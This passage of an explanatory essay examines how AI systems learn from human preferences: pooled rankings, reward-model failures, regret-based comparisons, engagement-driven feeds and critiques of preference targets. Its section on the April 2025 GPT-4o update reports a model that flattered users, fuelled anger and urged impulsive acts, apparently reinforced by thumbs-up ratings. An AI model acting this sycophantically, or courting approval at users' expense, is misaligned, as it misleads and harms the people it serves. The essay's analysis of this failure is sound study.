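B ranks first in the pooled ranking, although most people prefer A to B. If C, which nobody ranks first, were removed, A would rank above B. The pooled ranking therefore violates property alpha, even though every person in the example has a consistent ranking.

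Ge and colleagues (2024) found a failure that is harder to excuse, in which a reward model gives the reply that everybody prefers a lower score. They studied reward models that score a reply by a weighted sum of its features, such as detail and warmth. In their example, 60 per cent of people like both features equally, while 40 per cent dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Everybody prefers a reply with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth than another, since each group gains 0.01. But the weights also have to fit everyone's comparisons of other replies, which differ much more in detail. The resulting weight on detail is more than twice the weight on warmth, so the preferred reply scores lower.

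When *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulated this example with 2,000 comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model made the error in all 30 runs, while a voting rule designed to respect unanimous preferences never made it. Both methods ranked the same reply first, so the error did no harm to a system that gives only its top-ranked reply. The error comes from forcing the score into a simple formula, since a plain Borda count always respects unanimity.

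Some researchers have proposed replacing the single score. Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to people with different preferences causes an unavoidable loss of welfare, and that Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Nash learning is a method for finding a way of replying that no alternative would beat in a vote. It still picks A in the example of the 60 and the 40 if nobody votes in error, because votes don't measure how much anyone gains. To measure that, a developer has to ask a different question, such as what each person would give up to get the reply they want.

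### Mistakes about how people compare

Developers usually assume that evaluators comparing short clips of a robot moving judge each clip by its total reward and tend to pick the one with more. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people may instead judge by *regret*, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier world of L and R, where only R earns a reward, one clip shows an agent in L moving to R. It earns 0 in that period, but this is the best move, so its regret is 0. Another clip shows an agent in R moving to L. It earns 1, but the move is a mistake that leaves it with a future worth 9.1 instead of 10, so its regret is 0.9.

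An evaluator who judges decisions will pick the first clip. A developer who thinks the evaluator is adding up rewards will conclude that L earns more than R, and will train the robot to go to L and stay there. Comparisons of complete replies to a single request largely avoid this problem because they leave out no later decisions. The problem could return when people compare parts of a long task, such as an hour of a system's work on a week-long project.

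A larger sample doesn't correct a wrong assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests this with a simulated worker who compares pairs of possible careers, caring about wages and working conditions. A model with the right formula for her preferences found a job-search policy worth 99.9 per cent of the best possible one after only 25 comparisons. A flexible neural network needed 5,000. A model that ignored differences in working conditions stayed at about 91 per cent however many comparisons it received. DPO levelled off at around 95 per cent, because it learned too little about situations that rarely appeared in the careers she compared.

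These results come from a small artificial problem in which the researcher wrote the worker's utility function and could check the answer against it. Nobody has such a function for chatbot users, so a developer can't measure the corresponding loss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also collect ratings from users, who judge replies to their own requests. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

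According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so OpenAI thinks they probably made the sycophancy worse.

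The model's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how much people use the model. If users tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. The testers' unease was more informative because it came from a different source, people who had studied how the model was supposed to behave.

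A thumbs-up is also weaker evidence than a comparison, because the user approves of one reply without seeing what else the model could have written. Someone who asks whether to resign on the spot and gets an enthusiastic yes may click the button without ever seeing a reply about how she would pay her rent. She also clicks before she finds out how resigning turns out. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

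This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. User ratings can still be useful since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the episode shows that people can approve of individual replies from a model whose overall behaviour its developer considers bad for them.

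### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies make a similar inference from clicks, replies and viewing time, which they collect in far larger numbers than ratings. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a post for at least two minutes. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when posts appeared in date order.

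Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether users wanted the posts this ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

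Users rated the posts chosen by the ranking slightly higher overall than those in the date-ordered set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. The ranking also selected posts that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. After reading its political posts, people said they felt worse about that side.

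Visits can get longer even when the ranking selects political posts that people say they don't want. A man might spend ten minutes arguing under a post that infuriates him, and the ranking will count each reply in the post's favour. He chose to reply rather than leave the post unanswered, but he had no option to avoid seeing it.

Milli and colleagues also built a third selection for each user, from the ten posts the person most wanted among those collected. It contained less anger and partisanship, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They contrast this with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. What people say they want may therefore reflect their considered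 wishes better than their clicks do, and still not be good for them or for anyone else.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the third selection drew on only about 20 posts per person. The study also measured reactions to single posts, not whether anyone's life went better or worse. Still, by asking about both sets of posts, it could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's own choices of whom to follow, which earlier studies often couldn't do.

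A later study suggests that the kind of engagement matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. People's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking promoted. The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

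The posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to did so much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to object to them, and that the ranking algorithm counts these replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

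They present this as a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, the main problem is how X interprets replies. X could produce a better ranking from the same behavioural data by treating angry replies as complaints, but it would have to judge what users meant.

### The case against preferences as a target

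Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better data and models of choice won't be enough, because human preferences are the wrong target. They oppose a set of views they call *preferentist*, which hold that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents must do so. These views also hold that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

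Their objection is partly about scope. They accept that a single score can work for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people readily trade comfort against time. But evaluators who judged which travel plan was better haven't said how much travel should matter in someone's life compared with her friends or her work. She may have no settled ranking of such things, and a system that scores them anyway treats a hard choice as though it had a correct answer.

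Preferences also change. When a person learns more, a system might reasonably serve the preferences she would have with full information. But people also adapt to bad circumstances, such as an oppressive household or an addictive app, and the preferences that result aren't better informed than the ones they replaced. A system that aims only to satisfy a person's preferences may even have a reason to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

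For systems that serve many people, supporters of aggregation often appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if each person's preferences and the system's satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, which developers don't usually collect. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but many of the same users might think that such a model shouldn't exist. Pooled votes can also differ from summed welfare. In the case of the 60 and the 40, A wins the pooled vote, but B has the higher equally weighted sum of welfare.

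One proposal is that developers should aim at standards suited to a system's role instead of preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits that it is unsure what a person wants, helps her make a hard choice without making it for her, and refuses to harm other people on her behalf. When evaluators judge which content is harmful, developers might give more weight to the judgments of the people it would hurt most, who often know more about the harm. Under equal weighting, a slur that most evaluators don't recognise would count as harmless.

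### Useful replies and reasoned judgements

A developer can answer that training a useful system does not require a measure of welfare, and that the score should be judged by whether it improves the replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* takes roughly this position. It accepts that RLHF can produce useful behaviour but denies that this amounts to welfare analysis, because the comparisons leave much about the reward undetermined and the result depends on how developers combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would agree about narrow tasks. They think RLHF already works mostly by teaching systems standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that engineers misdescribe it when they say it matches anyone's preferences.

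This is a good defence of a system that corrects grammar, because anyone who knows the language can check the result. It is weaker for personal advice, where a reply can seem useful at the time and turn out badly months later. OpenAI named the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as one of the main lessons of the GPT-4o episode. A developer who relies on this defence also cannot claim that a higher score means users are better off without separate evidence of how they fared.

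Developers can also seek more considered judgements by giving evaluators time, sources and a written standard, and asking them to explain their choices. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own replies according to a short list of written principles, and AI-generated comparisons replace human judgements of harmfulness. Researchers in *scalable oversight* study whether people working with an AI system can supervise tasks they couldn't judge alone, which might help the evaluator who can't tell whether the assets have really grown.

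These methods address carelessness and some false beliefs, and they make the standard visible, so critics can dispute it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome several of them for that reason. But written principles shift much of the decision from the evaluators to whoever writes the principles. When a language model makes the comparisons, its training also affects the result, and the scores no longer reflect the judgements of any identifiable group of people.

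A developer who adopts the ideal of a good assistant still needs comparisons. The developer will probably show evaluators two replies, ask which one a good assistant would give, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn their answers into scores, as before. For the woman who wonders whether to resign on the spot, evaluators might favour a reply that asks about her savings and suggests waiting a day. They can see that this reply is more careful than an enthusiastic yes, but whether she would be better off leaving the job depends on facts about her life that may be unavailable to both them and the model.
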